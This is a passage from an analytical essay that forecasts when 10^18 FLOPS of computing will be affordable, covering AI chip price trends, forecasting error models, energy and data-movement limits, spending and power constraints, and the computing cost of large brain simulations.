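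Epoch AI then did its own study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, using their speed at 32-bit precision. According to a summary by Hyperbolic, a company that rents out GPUs, FLOPS per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for all GPUs and every 2.07 years for those common in machine learning research. At these rates, a tenfold increase takes 8.2 and 6.9 years, respectively.

A list of models treats a chip that nobody bought like one that sold by the million. Epoch AI's newest study avoids this by starting from sales. It covers 24 AI chips and every quarter from 2023 to 2025, and for each quarter it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

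performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

Performance here means the theoretical number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so splitting one 16-bit operation into two 8-bit ones does not increase it. Measured this way, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it grows tenfold every 5.8 years, or every 4.5 to 7.5 years across the interval.

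Three years is a short period, and the growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend fitted in the summer of 2024 would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped. The study also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

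However, a comparison over a longer period supports the 5.8-year figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip, delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016. Over nine years, that averages out to a tenfold gain every 5.7 years.

### Gains from precision and specialised circuits

Some of this progress came from changes that chip makers can make only once, or a few times at most.

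Lower precision is the most obvious way to make each operation cheaper. Halving the number of significant digits shrinks the circuit that multiplies two numbers to roughly a quarter of its size, and shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move. Specialised circuits help as well. An ordinary processor handles a separate instruction for every few multiplications, while the matrix units in an AI chip multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which spreads the overhead of each instruction over hundreds of operations. Programs that can't arrange their work into such blocks get little benefit.

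The effect is easy to see when one compares an H100 at $26,000 with a Rubin GPU at $55,000, the price Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large customers:

| What is compared | H100, petaflops | Rubin, petaflops | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 16 bits | 0.99 | 4 | 1.9 times |
| Both at 8 bits | 1.98 | 17.5 | 4.2 times |
| Each at its lowest precision (8 and 4 bits) | 1.98 | 35 | 8.4 times |

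The gain between the same two chips therefore ranges from 1.9 to 8.4 times. There is no gain at 64 bits, where Rubin's theoretical speed is 33 teraflops and the H100s in Microsoft's Eagle achieve 39 teraflops each on HPL.

Counting bits, as Epoch AI does, corrects for shorter numbers but not for how designers divide the chip between high and low precision. An H100 processes the same number of bits per second at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. Rubin processes more than twice as many bits per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so its designers evidently gave priority to low precision. A forecaster whose brain model needs 16-bit numbers should therefore expect a smaller gain than the 4.2 times measured in bits.

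*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, criticises "Huang's law" for mixing precisions from 16 bits down to 4, which gives nearly twice the progress that they find. The "law" is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and in Epoch AI's comparison it amounts to a tenfold increase in chip speed every 3.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider it implausible that such reductions in precision could continue. Little room is left, because going from 64 bits to 4 took four halvings, and two more would leave a single bit, which can distinguish only two values.

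Better memory and faster connections between chips can produce similar jumps. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, the GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200, but Rubin scores only 2.2 times as high as the GB300. Extrapolating from the first jump would overestimate the second almost fourfold.

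### How much of the growth is spending

AI supercomputers have grown far faster than any of these price trends. Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 of them from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, the TOP500 and systematic web searches. They calculated each machine's speed by adding up the theoretical speeds of its chips. If the owner hadn't published the hardware cost, they estimated it from chip numbers and prices. They fitted growth rates to the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

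At 16-bit precision, the speed of these leading machines grew 2.5-fold per year, which is tenfold every two and a half years. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and power use 2.0-fold. Speed is the money spent multiplied by the speed each dollar buys, so

growth in FLOPS per dollar = 2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32 per year

decade time = 1 / log₁₀(1.32) = about 8 years

On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth came from larger budgets and 30% from better value for money. Applying the 2.5-fold growth to a fixed budget would repeat the roadmap's mistake with the TOP500 trend, but on a larger scale.

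Individual record holders show even less improvement. Summit, the leader in 2019, cost about $200 million for 3.46 exaflops at 16-bit precision, or $58 million per exaflop. Frontier cost $42 million per exaflop and Colossus $35 million. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit but cost 35 times as much. These ratios are rough, since Pilz and colleagues think their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the truth in 90% of cases, and governments often get larger discounts than companies. The data set also covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

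The data centres built since then have grown even faster. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment draws 1,246 MW and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, or about 2,900 exaflops at 8 bits. Under Epoch AI's cost model, described in *Methodology*, each gigawatt of computing equipment costs $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction and land, which puts Colossus 2 at about $47 billion. Pilz and colleagues had projected from their trends a 1-gigawatt machine with $25 billion of hardware in June 2027, and Colossus 2 has already passed both figures.

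Its servers and network alone still cost about $11 million per 8-bit exaflop, which is high partly because much of the equipment is older than Vera Rubin.

The split between spending and efficiency has hardly changed either. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold per year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold per year. Since the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat, power capacity can reasonably stand in for spending. On that basis, computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold per year, or tenfold in 6.5 years, and spending again accounts for about 70% of the growth in computing power.

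10^18 FLOPS can be easily affordable for the richest companies and still too expensive for almost everyone else. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading machine in 2030 will run at 2 × 10^22 FLOPS at 16 bits and cost $200 billion, which is still $10 million for each of its 20,000 exaflops.

### Affordable for whom?

When 10^18 FLOPS becomes affordable depends on who is buying and at what numerical precision. The dates below assume that today's prices fall at measured rates. For AI hardware, the price per FLOPS falls tenfold every 5.8 years based on Epoch AI's chip sales data, or every 8.4 years based on Pilz and colleagues' figures before rounding. For 64-bit computing, it fell tenfold every 6.7 years from Roadrunner to El Capitan.

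| Budget for 10^18 FLOPS | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 2022 | already possible | already possible | already possible |
| $1 million | 2042 | 2035–2039 | 2031–2034 | 2030–2031 |
| $1,000 | 2062 | 2052–2064 | 2049–2059 | 2047–2056 |

The 64-bit date for $1 million is the same as the roadmap's date for ordinary computers. The match is partly luck, since the calculation uses current dollars and only two machines, but the 2042 forecast has held up well so far. The dates in the bottom row are much less reliable because they assume that a rate measured over a few years will continue for decades.

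A **state project** has a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, which can already buy 10^18 FLOPS at every precision. But a government rarely gives one project the whole machine. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that half the time on Lux, a new American supercomputer at Oak Ridge, is reserved for a single national AI programme. Precision also matters, since Lux performs 20 exaflops at 8 bits but only 0.317 at 64.

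A large AI company can afford thousands of exaflops at low precision. It also needs far more than the final system will use, because its researchers run experiments and its customers use existing models. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. So if the first human-level system needs 10^18 FLOPS to run, the project that develops it will need to afford much more.

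A **university laboratory** could rent a 16-bit exaflop for a day ($66,000), or perhaps a week, to test a model that someone else had developed, but keeping one for a year would cost $24 million. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand AI chips, even briefly, can be prohibitively expensive for academics. This limit matters if progress depends on many groups trying different ideas, as Moravec and Bostrom assumed when they based their forecasts on when ordinary researchers would get the hardware.

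The strictest standard is **one worker's wage**, which matters for forecasts of AI replacing human labour on a large scale. If an employee costs $50 an hour, a 16-bit exaflop at $2,800 an hour is about 55 times too expensive. At the two rates of improvement, it would reach $50 between 2037 and 2041, if rents follow chip prices. An hourly comparison is better than the roadmap's $1 million because it accounts for electricity and for a machine's ability to work around the clock.

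Affordability depends more on the brain estimate than on the price trend. Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOPS is almost exactly the theoretical 16-bit speed of one H100, which rents for $2.74 an hour. If he is right, and if someone has the software, the hardware for a human-level worker already costs less per hour than the minimum wage in most rich countries. If the requirement is instead the roadmap's 10^22 FLOPS for an electrophysiological model, an hour of computing costs about $28 million.

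## How uncertain is an extrapolated date?

A date like 2042 looks precise because the usual calculation extends a line with a fixed starting point and slope, which crosses the target in exactly one year. With error bars based on the track record of other technologies, the roadmap's 2042 becomes a range from about 2030 to 2068, even if the brain estimate is exactly right.

A logarithmic plot makes most of this uncertainty hard to see. Almost anything that has grown for decades looks straight on a chart that covers fifteen powers of ten. A computer three times slower than the trend sits below the line by only 3% of the chart's height.

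The fitted line also makes a doubtful assumption about bad years. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, the usual model is

y(t) = y₀ + μt + e(t)

where μ is the yearly rate of change and e(t) is that year's deviation from the line. The deviations are independent, so if progress falls behind one year, the model expects it to be back on the line the next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead:

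y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In this model, each year starts where the last one ended, then adds the average rate μ and a random shock n(t). A shortfall from a bad year persists unless later above-average growth makes up for it. Supercomputers have behaved more like this, since the record speed had fallen behind the 2008 trend by 2019 and has never caught up.

### How the error grows

For a random walk, the variance of the forecast error is

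variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance. The second comes from uncertainty about the true rate of progress, which is estimated by averaging the m noisy changes. That average has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the variance by τ². The second term is larger when the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back.

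Forecasters also have to estimate K, and doing so multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is close to 1 for a long record but infinite at m = 3. Epoch AI's study of AI chip prices covers only 2023 to 2025. Its quarterly figures would help to estimate K but not the rate, because the estimated rate in this model depends only on the first and last values.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost records for 66 technologies, including beer, polyethylene and hard disks. They dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement. For the other 53, they went back to every possible starting year, estimated the rate and the noise from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

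The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The reason seems to be that good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad. A parameter θ allows for this:

variance = K² × [(1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the rescaled errors of all the technologies fit a single bell-shaped curve, Student's t distribution. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the overall width of the error band isn't independent evidence for their model. How the errors grow with the forecast horizon is better evidence. Their forecasts also became more accurate as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they could test properly.

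The band may still be too optimistic for projections more than about eleven years ahead, because progress over those horizons tended to be slower than forecast. The technologies were also chosen with hindsight, since nobody forecasting in 1970 could have known which trends would look significant decades later.

### Ten and thirty years ahead

The data include two long records from computing. The price of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year in natural logarithms over 38 years, with K = 0.24. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, fell by 0.45 a year over 37 years, with K = 0.38. For transistors ten years ahead, the formula gives

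standard deviation = 0.24 × √22.9 = 1.15

Two standard deviations, roughly a 95% band, equal 2.30, which corresponds to a factor of e^2.30, or 10, in either direction. At thirty years the standard deviation is 2.41, so the same band spans a factor of 125 in either direction.

| Technology and horizon | Central forecast | 95% range | Error expressed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 10 years | 150 times cheaper | 15 to 1,500 times | ± 5 years |
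| Transistors, 30 years | 3.3 million times | 26,000 to 410 million times | ± 10 years |
| DRAM, 10 years | 90 times cheaper | 2.3 to 3,500 times | ± 8 years |
| DRAM, 30 years | 730,000 times | 330 to 1.6 billion times | ± 17 years |

The last column divides the error by the yearly rate of progress. Predicted prices can be wrong by a factor of thousands while the predicted date is wrong by less than two decades. This is a point in favour of forecasting dates from fast trends.

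Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are noisier. The growth rate behind the roadmap's 2042 date means log cost falls by 0.36 a year, and a typical technology improving at that rate has a noise level K of about 0.29. With the roughly sixty years of data in McCallum's table, the 95% range for when $1 million buys 10^18 FLOPS is 2030 to 2068, and the central two-thirds range is 2035 to 2053.

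The same method would have given fair warning about supercomputers. In 2008 the TOP500 trend rested on 15 years of lists. Even if record speeds were no noisier than transistor prices, the 95% band for November 2026 extends to a factor of 63 on either side of the projection. The fastest machine has fallen short by a factor of 44, which is a large miss but inside the band. (The comparison is rough, because the formula was tested on costs, and record speeds also depend on budgets.)

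### Does progress come from time or from production?

A straight-line forecast assumes that progress depends on the calendar. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed in 1936 that costs depend on how much an industry has produced. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two ideas, along with four others, on 62 technologies:

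Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−rt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is total production so far, and B, r and w are constants fitted to each technology. Like Farmer and Lafond, they made forecasts from past years and checked them. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. A formula that combined time and production fitted the old data well but predicted new data so badly that they dropped it.

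The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If x grows at a rate g, so that x = A × e^(gt), substituting for t turns Moore's law into Wright's law with w = r/g. The economist Sahal had pointed this out earlier, and the 62 technologies fit his formula closely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 study, found that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

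So it is hard to distinguish the laws using past data, but their forecasts differ greatly if production growth changes. If cumulative production starts growing half as fast, the decade time doubles under Wright's law but stays the same under Moore's law. This matters for AI chips, whose production is growing unusually fast. Under Wright's law, some of today's progress is due to this boom and will stop when the boom ends.

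Nagy and colleagues also measured how fast forecast errors grow. Based on their fitted values, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 7 after thirty. These factors are smaller than those in the table above because they describe a typical error rather than a 95% band, and because most of the 62 technologies improve much more slowly than computers.

### Sandberg's simulation

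Price trends are only one source of uncertainty about brain emulation. Sandberg's 2014 model combines several by drawing random values for each and repeating the calculation 100,000 times. Every run draws:

- **Required detail**, centred on the electrophysiology level with a spread of about one level, which determines the required compute.
- **A budget** between $1 million and $1 billion.
- **A curve for computing per dollar**, fitted to a random resample of historical data, so that each run has a slightly different history.
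- **A scanning date.** Serious research starts at some point within 30 years, and scanning succeeds about 10 years later, with a standard deviation of 10.
- **A neuroscience date**, counted from the same start but with a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg considered this the hardest part to estimate.

In Sandberg's model, the emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Sandberg ran the model with two sets of data and two types of curve. One type was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off.

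| Curve | Middle half of arrival dates | Median | Hardware never good enough | Last to arrive: hardware / scanning / neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, data from Koh and Magee | 2053–2080 | 2064 | 20% of runs | 56% / 8% / 35% |
| Sigmoid, data from Nordhaus | 2047–2074 | 2059 | 51% of runs | 32% / 17% / 51% |
| Exponential | 2101–2129 | 2115 | none | mostly hardware |

The medians count only the runs in which emulation arrives. If the other runs are included, the main version's median moves from 2064 to around 2070, and the Nordhaus version has no median date because emulation never arrives in most of its runs.

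The middle half of each version's dates spans 27 or 28 years, but the exponential's range doesn't overlap with the others. Changing the curve moves the median by 51 years. Someone who saw only one version would underestimate the uncertainty by about half.

The exponential gives a later date than the sigmoid because it follows the long-run average growth rate, while a sigmoid can continue the faster post-2000 growth for decades before it levels off. Many runs reach their target before then. The exponential's line also passes below the newest machines. Farmer and Lafond's method avoids this by starting from the latest observation, but it still has to average the growth rate over some period.

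The sigmoid has a different weakness. Data from before the curve levels off contain very little information about where it will do so. In the main version, the 90% range for computing per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the upper end, one dollar buys 3 × 10^52 instructions per second. Sandberg cites a physical estimate that a computer using single atoms as bits could perform 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, so a dollar would have to buy three trillion kilograms of such a computer.

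Sandberg called the probabilities highly model-dependent and described the inputs as his own guesses. I trust the model least on neuroscience, because nothing in it measures progress there. I trust it most on the narrower result that only 2.4% of successful runs give a date before 2040 under the main assumptions. That figure rises to 10% with the Nordhaus data.

### Energy per operation

Random walks and fitted curves assume that the future will resemble the past, but physics gives some idea of where the trend must slow. The Landauer limit at room temperature is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy used by today's logic gates at a thousand to a million times that per switch. Chips can't close this gap completely, because heat would randomly flip a switch working near the limit.

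Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of the room is usable. CMOS is the technology behind practically all of today's processors. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

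They then drew each value at random from a plausible range. The wires are a serious obstacle because their capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007, even as transistors have shrunk. The central estimate for the efficiency ceiling is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, compared with every 1.5 years before that. At the slower pace, chips would reach the ceiling in about 2043. The estimate of the ceiling has a standard deviation of a factor of five, which moves the date by about six years in either direction.

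*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It puts the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation and describes progress as already flattening. But the efficiency that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists for Nvidia's newest chip implies about 56 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, so the 100-femtojoule minimum can apply only to operations on longer numbers, if it applies at all.

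Even at Ho and colleagues' ceiling on energy efficiency, a 16-bit exaflop machine would draw 3.4 kilowatts and use about $2,400 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the machine cost $1,000, its owner would spend another $1,000 on electricity every five months. A machine with the 10^22 FLOPS needed for an electrophysiological model of the brain would draw 34 megawatts, while a brain runs on 20 watts.

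Sandberg also projected energy use. Most of the simulated emulations needed far more power than a brain, and some needed more than the world's electricity production. The model leaves out the cost of that power, so its hardware dates may be too early. After 2050, many of its efficiency curves approach or pass the Landauer limit, which would require reversible computing, a way of calculating without erasing bits that is still undeveloped.

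### Moving data

Moving data was already a bigger problem than arithmetic when Kogge's panel studied exaflop machines, and it still is. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), fetching a 64-bit number from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an operation on the chip takes only a few. Faster arithmetic alone therefore saves little energy if the program keeps fetching new data.

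The problem gets worse as machines grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out how large an AI training run can get before communication slows it down. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. When more chips share a multiplication, each chip does less arithmetic but has to move more data for each operation.

Delays add a second limit. A neural network's layers have to run in order, and so do the batches of training data, so extra chips can't shorten every delay. For a three-month run on 2024 hardware, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that efficiency starts to fall at about 10^28 FLOP, a sustained speed of roughly 1,300 exaflops, and that a run above 10^31 FLOP would be impossible. At the growth rate of the time, developers would reach 10^28 FLOP in about 2027 and 10^31 FLOP in about 2031.

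Better connections between chips could raise these limits by perhaps a factor of 100. Beyond that, AI models would need larger batches and fewer layers. A straight line through the speeds of past machines doesn't account for these limits, because a machine's theoretical speed is the sum of its chips' speeds, even if the chips can't work together efficiently.

### Researchers, factories and money

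Moore's law has also become more expensive to maintain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers has had to grow by about 7% a year to keep the same pace. Leading chip factories now cost tens of billions of dollars each, so fewer companies can afford to build them. If research budgets stopped growing, the trend would probably slow even if chips were still far from their physical limits.

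AI might supply the missing researchers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that computing and investment will keep growing exponentially until 2030, and it lists the automation of research among the few things that could change these trends. The others are investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

Spending is the more immediate problem, since it accounts for about 70% of the growth in leading AI supercomputers. So far, its growth shows little sign of stopping. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But another three years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion, more than four times what the whole world invested in data centres in 2025 ($565 billion).

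OpenAI's plans already suggest slightly slower growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that the company's capacity grew threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and will have grown 2.5-fold a year since then if it has 12 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2027.

The *Compute Forecast* from the forecasting project AI 2027 attributes 1.35-fold annual growth in computing power to better chips and 1.65-fold to making more of them. Together these give a tenfold increase every 2.9 years. If the boom ended and chip production levelled off, the computing power of each year's new chips would take 7.7 years to grow tenfold. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* similarly expects growth in computing power for AI training to become three to four times slower after 2027–2029.

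Larger projects also take longer to build. xAI finished the first version of Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a very large data centre and four to five for Meta's Hyperion. Investors therefore have to commit money long before they know whether the previous generation of AI has paid off.

### Waiting for the grid

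A shortage of electricity may slow growth first. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need two million chips and 9 gigawatts in 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the chips and money were feasible but expected power to be the main constraint. Companies can partly avoid this constraint by spreading one training run over several sites.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) published newer figures in November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that 93 large AI sites had reached 17 gigawatts in September, ten times as much as two years earlier. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and the IEA expects some of them never to be built. It also expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and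 power equipment to last for years.

Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* adds that new transmission lines can take three to five times as long as new solar and wind farms. The IEA expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data centres by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI. That is growth of about 1.5-fold a year from a base of 17 gigawatts, compared with more than threefold over the past two years. The true slowdown would be larger, because many AI chips are already running in other data centres.

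If energy efficiency keeps improving at the 1.34-fold a year that Pilz and colleagues measured, the total computing power of AI data centres would then take about 3.2 years to grow tenfold, compared with 1.6 years at the recent pace.

### Predictions that the trend would end

People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times, and so far engineers have usually found a way round the obstacle. In the early 2000s, the semiconductor industry's own roadmap projected that current leaking through switched-off transistors would soon use more power than the switching itself. According to Ho and colleagues, chip makers avoided this by moving to FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that leak far less, and a 2014 study attributed less than 2% of a processor's energy use to leakage.

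Ho and colleagues also cite an estimate that the technology of 2005 could never deliver more than about 10 billion 64-bit FLOPS per watt. The most efficient supercomputer now delivers 73 billion. The estimate may have been correct for the technology of 2005, but engineers have since replaced that technology. Ho and colleagues' own ceiling has the same limitation, since it excludes optical computing, reversible computing and chips that calculate inside their memory.

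The longer record is even more encouraging. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, the energy for one useful operation has fallen by more than twelve orders of magnitude since the 1940s, from about 100 joules to picojoules. No single technology could have produced that drop. Farmer and Lafond likewise found that trends sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

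Still, progress has continued at a slower rate. Energy efficiency now takes almost twice as long to double as it did before 2000, and supercomputers fell far behind their old pace after Dennard scaling ended. The failed warnings are a good reason to expect further progress, though not necessarily at the old rate.

Existing chip technology can probably improve enough to deliver a 16-bit exaflop for $1 million, which is projected for 2035–2039. The $1,000 version is projected for 2052–2064, after CMOS is estimated to reach its limit, so it would need a replacement for CMOS if the electricity is also to be affordable.

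## Can an exaflop machine run a model of a human brain?

LineShine has run a network with as many neurons as a human brain and roughly as many synapses. The team hasn't published how fast the simulation ran, and no other simulation of that size seems to have come close to real time. The network isn't a copy of anyone's brain, because nobody has the wiring map or the measurements of individual cells needed to make one.

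### IBM's forecast for 2019

In November 2009, an IBM team under Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Modha (2009) predicted that a human-scale simulation might run in near real time in 2019, given an exaflop machine with 4 petabytes of memory. Carlsmith cites the team's paper, by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, for the figure of 10^18.

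IBM got there by scaling up its own result. The team's computer, Dawn, offered 0.5 petaflops and 144 terabytes of memory. It simulated 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, about 4.5% of the human cortex, at 1/83 of real time. If everything grows in proportion, the whole cortex in real time needs

speed = 0.5 petaflops × 83 / 0.045 = 0.92 exaflops

memory = 144 terabytes / 0.045 = 3.2 petabytes

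IBM rounded both figures up and took the date from the TOP500 trend, so it arrived at the same year as the roadmap. Horst Simon, who co-wrote the paper, bet against that date a year later.

The slowdown of 83 depends on how often the simulated neurons fire, because more frequent firing gives the simulation more work to do. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) puts the same IBM simulator's slowdown at 643 for each spike per second in the average firing rate, so a slowdown of 83 implies an average of only 0.13 spikes per second. By the same scaling, Carlsmith's range for real neurons, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, corresponds to about 0.7 to 7 exaflops. IBM's figure was therefore reasonable near the bottom of that range but too low for higher firing rates.

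The scaling also assumes that a bigger computer has Dawn's capabilities in the same proportions. Dawn had about 0.29 bytes of memory for every FLOPS. The forecast machine would have 0.004, and its processors would have to work through each byte 83 times as often.

### What teams have run since

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than real time | Biological detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
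| IBM, 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.6 trillion | Dawn | 83 | Simple neurons, synapses that learn, wiring statistics from mammals |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Sequoia | 1,542 | Parts of a planned computer chip |
| K computer | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | K computer | 322 | Spiking network, 4 spikes per second |
| RIKEN, 2022 | 45 billion | 35 trillion | Fugaku | Not given | Cortex, thalamus and cerebellum |
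| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | Identical simple neurons, fitted to brain scans |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 | Hundreds of compartments per neuron, no learning |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine | Not given | Simple neurons, regional wiring from brain scans, no learning |
| Jülich, planned | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | No full-scale run reported | Simple neurons, random wiring |

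The 2012 run reached a human number of synapses seven years before IBM's forecast date, though it ran at a tiny fraction of real-time speed. Modha (2012) cautioned in *1014*, "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain." The program simulated 2.08 billion copies of a processing core from TrueNorth, a chip that IBM was developing. The chip's designers had used simplified versions of neurons and synapses to save power, space and money. The 10^14 synapses met a target that the Pentagon's research agency had set for brain-like hardware.

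Fugaku's largest run is harder to assess. RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) describes a simulation of only 45 billion neurons under the heading "Human-Scale Brain Simulation of 86 Billion Neurons", and it gives no speed for the full run.

Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and adjusted their model to match scans of brain activity, both at rest and during a visual task. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) points out that the run covered roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses with roughly a tenth of the FLOPS of an exascale machine, and concludes that today's largest computers are in the right range for modelling every synapse. They are about the right size, but Lu's run took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. A machine ten times bigger, simulating ten times as many synapses, would be just as slow.

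The planned run on JUPITER has attracted the most attention, but reports are unclear about whether it has happened. In January 2026, Futurism wrote that the team had shown that a network the size of the human cortex could run on JUPITER, but also described the simulation as still to come. The underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), shows that the run had not happened by the time of publication in December 2025. The team's largest network ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. It had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about a ninetieth of the planned neurons and a fortieth of the planned synapses.

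The computing centre's rules prevented larger runs, so the team estimated what they would require. Four processes each built their own share of a much bigger network, as if thousands of other processes were building the rest. This shows how much memory the network would take up and how long it would take to set up, but not how fast it would run, because the network can't be simulated without the other processes. The figures of 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER are extrapolated from this work. No full-scale run, or measured speed for one, seems to have appeared since.

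Another team, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), reached 10^14 first. *CerebroSim* used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). The main calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper doesn't state how much brain time it covered, so the simulation could have run near real time or hundreds of times slower.

### How slow would an exaflop machine be?

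IBM's method from 2009 also works on the later runs that do have a published speed:

required speed = machine's speed × slowdown × (synapses wanted / synapses simulated)

Simulating 10^14 synapses in real time would take 18 exaflops, based on the Sequoia run and that machine's HPL speed of 16.3 petaflops. The run by Lu and colleagues gives 14 to 25 exaflops, if a tenth of an exascale machine means 100 petaflops. IBM's 2009 run gives about 15 exaflops if its neurons fired four times per second, as those in the K computer simulation did. These estimates are closer than one would expect, given how much the models differ and how roughly some of the machine speeds are known.

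With the software of those years, an exaflop machine would therefore run such a network perhaps 15 to 25 times slower than real time. At one spike per second, the 2009 result falls to about 4 exaflops. For a brain with 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14, which is also within the range of published counts, all these figures are ten times higher.

Adding biological detail changes the result far more. Henry Markram, who led the European Union's Human Brain Project, also estimated an exaflop, but for a very detailed model. The mouse cortex simulation gives an idea of what such a model takes to run. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), it covers 86 connected brain regions and follows electrical signals along the branches of each neuron. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a leader of the project, told GeekWire that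 simulating one second took no more than 32 seconds on Fugaku, and that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

Fugaku's HPL speed is 0.442 exaflops, and a human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, compared with 9 million in the model. Scaling by neurons gives

0.442 exaflops × 32 × (21 billion / 9 million) = about 33,000 exaflops

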